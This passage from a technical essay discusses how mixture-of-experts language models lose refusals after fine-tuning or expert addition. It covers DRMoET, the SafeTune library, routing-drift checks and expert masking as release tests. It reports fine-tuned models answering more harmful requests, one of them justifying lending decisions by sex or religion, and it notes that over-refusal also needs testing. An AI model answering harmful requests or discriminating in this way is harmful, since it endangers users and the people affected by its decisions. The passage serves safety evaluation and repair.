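Rerouting would matter less if the experts that took over were nearly as good as the ones they replaced. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, pursued this with a pretraining method called DRMoET. It estimates how much of the model's prediction error to attribute to each expert and gives experts with more attributed error a larger share of the training objective:

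$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\, i \in S(h_t)} g_i(h_t)\,\|E_i(h_t)\|\,\text{loss}_t$$

The sum runs over the tokens that expert $i$ processed, and $T$ is the total number of tokens in the batch. The size of an expert's output, $\|E_i(h_t)\|$, and its router weight determine how much of each token's error the expert receives.

To test the result, Teng and colleagues replaced each token's selected experts with the same number from the middle of the router's ranking. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 3.187 to 7.249 in an ordinary model and from 3.182 to 7.071 with DRMoET. The increase was 4.3% smaller with DRMoET, but both losses still more than doubled. The test was harsher than most routing drift.

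DRMoET raised a 10.3-billion-parameter model's average score on seven language and reasoning tests from 66.3% to 67.7%, so it did not require a trade-off with ordinary performance.

These experiments measure language modelling, not refusal, and a model can predict text well and still answer harmful requests. DRMoET also doesn't change the router's choices, so each expert trains only on the tokens it receives. For example, DRMoET can't teach an expert to refuse harmful chemistry questions if the router never sends it any. Experts added after pretraining get none of this preparation.

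A version aimed at safety would have to train refusals on alternative routes. During refusal training, a developer could randomly mask some of the selected experts so that the next-ranked experts also learn to refuse. This proposal might reduce the specialisation that makes experts useful. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* comes closer to this goal by repairing the experts behind unsafe answers as well as constraining the router.

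The most direct remedy for a new expert is to include refusals in its own training data, especially refusals of harmful requests on the new subject. In Morrison and colleagues' mathematics model, general instruction data alone reversed the fall in the HarmBench score.

### Testing refusal in the new subject

No protection covers every cause, so developers also need to test each updated model before release. The most important test is whether the model still refuses harmful requests, including ones specific to the subject it just learned.

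*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) shows why general tests aren't enough. It presents SafeTune, a library that measures how fine-tuning has changed a model's refusals and includes methods for repairing the damage. The paper demonstrates SafeTune on dense models and evaluates refusal and capability rather than routing, so the library would cover only part of what an MoE developer needs to check.

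In one case, fine-tuning a model on 1,035 loan decisions lowered its refusal rate on general harmful requests only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit unlawful discrimination in lending, the refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

The lending test probably used few prompts, since all its reported percentages match whole numbers out of 24. If it used 24, refusals fell from two to none and discriminatory justifications rose from 16 to 23. The rise in discriminatory justifications is better evidence of harm than the fall in refusals. The model already did poorly on this test before fine-tuning, but a developer could not have learned that from the general refusal rate.

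Small tests can also miss new failures. If an updated model answers 10% of harmful chemistry requests, a test with five such requests has a 59% chance of finding no failures. With 24 requests the chance is 8%, and with 45 it is below 1%.

The developer has to repeat these tests for every model and task, because damage is hard to predict. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four dense models on up to five harmless datasets each. The average refusal rate over seven benchmarks fell in 15 of the 16 resulting models. Training on mathematics lowered the rate by at most 5.6 points, while training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another.

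The choice of benchmark can also change the conclusion. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another public set. SafeTune scores AdvBench by looking for standard refusal openings, so part of the gap may come from refusals worded differently. Reading a sample of the answers would help a developer tell whether it does. The tests should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, since a model that refuses too much could pass every other test.

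### Checking the routes of harmful requests

A routing check can help developers explain a loss of refusals or spot the risk of one. The developer would run a fixed set of harmful requests through the aligned model and the updated one, then compare how often each model selects the safety-relevant experts and how much weight it gives them.

The comparison should cover answers as well as requests. Because the two models may write different answers, and routing depends on the words, the developer can attach the same written refusal to each request in both models. Routing normally changes somewhat after any training, so the developer should also run harmless requests on the same subjects to measure the general change.

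Kim and colleagues measured routing drift in this way on a fixed set of harmful requests, though only at each request's last token. Using such a measurement to decide whether to release a model is only a proposal. The measurement shouldn't replace the refusal tests, because routing and refusal can each change without the other.

### Masking the new experts

If the updated model refuses less, the developer can repeat the refusal tests with the new experts masked. When every old parameter is frozen, as in Zhao and colleagues' design, any difference in refusal must come from adding the new experts. When training has also changed other parts, the results need more interpretation:

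| Refusal with new experts running | Refusal with new experts masked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The new experts displace aligned ones or push towards answering |
| Low | Low | Training has damaged other parts, such as attention or the old experts |
| High | Low | The new experts provide refusals that the rest of the model has lost |
| High | High | No loss on these requests |

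Masking a new expert also brings back the old one, so masking alone can't show whether refusals stopped because the old expert was displaced or because the new expert's output makes the model more likely to answer. To test this, a developer could keep the new expert's place and weight but replace its output with zeros. If refusals returned, the new expert's output had been suppressing them. If they returned only when the old expert ran again, displacement would be the more likely cause. Zeroing an output also makes the layer's total output smaller, so the developer should check that the model still answers harmless questions normally.

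Researchers have often used masking to study existing experts, but masking new experts as a release test is a proposal. It would need no training and only one more run of the refusal tests. If masking restores refusals, the developer can withhold the new experts and retrain them with refusals on their subject. If it doesn't, the developer has to repair the rest of the model or return to an earlier version. For models in general, SafeTune already stores versions that a developer can restore and blocks the release of any version that misses its safety thresholds.
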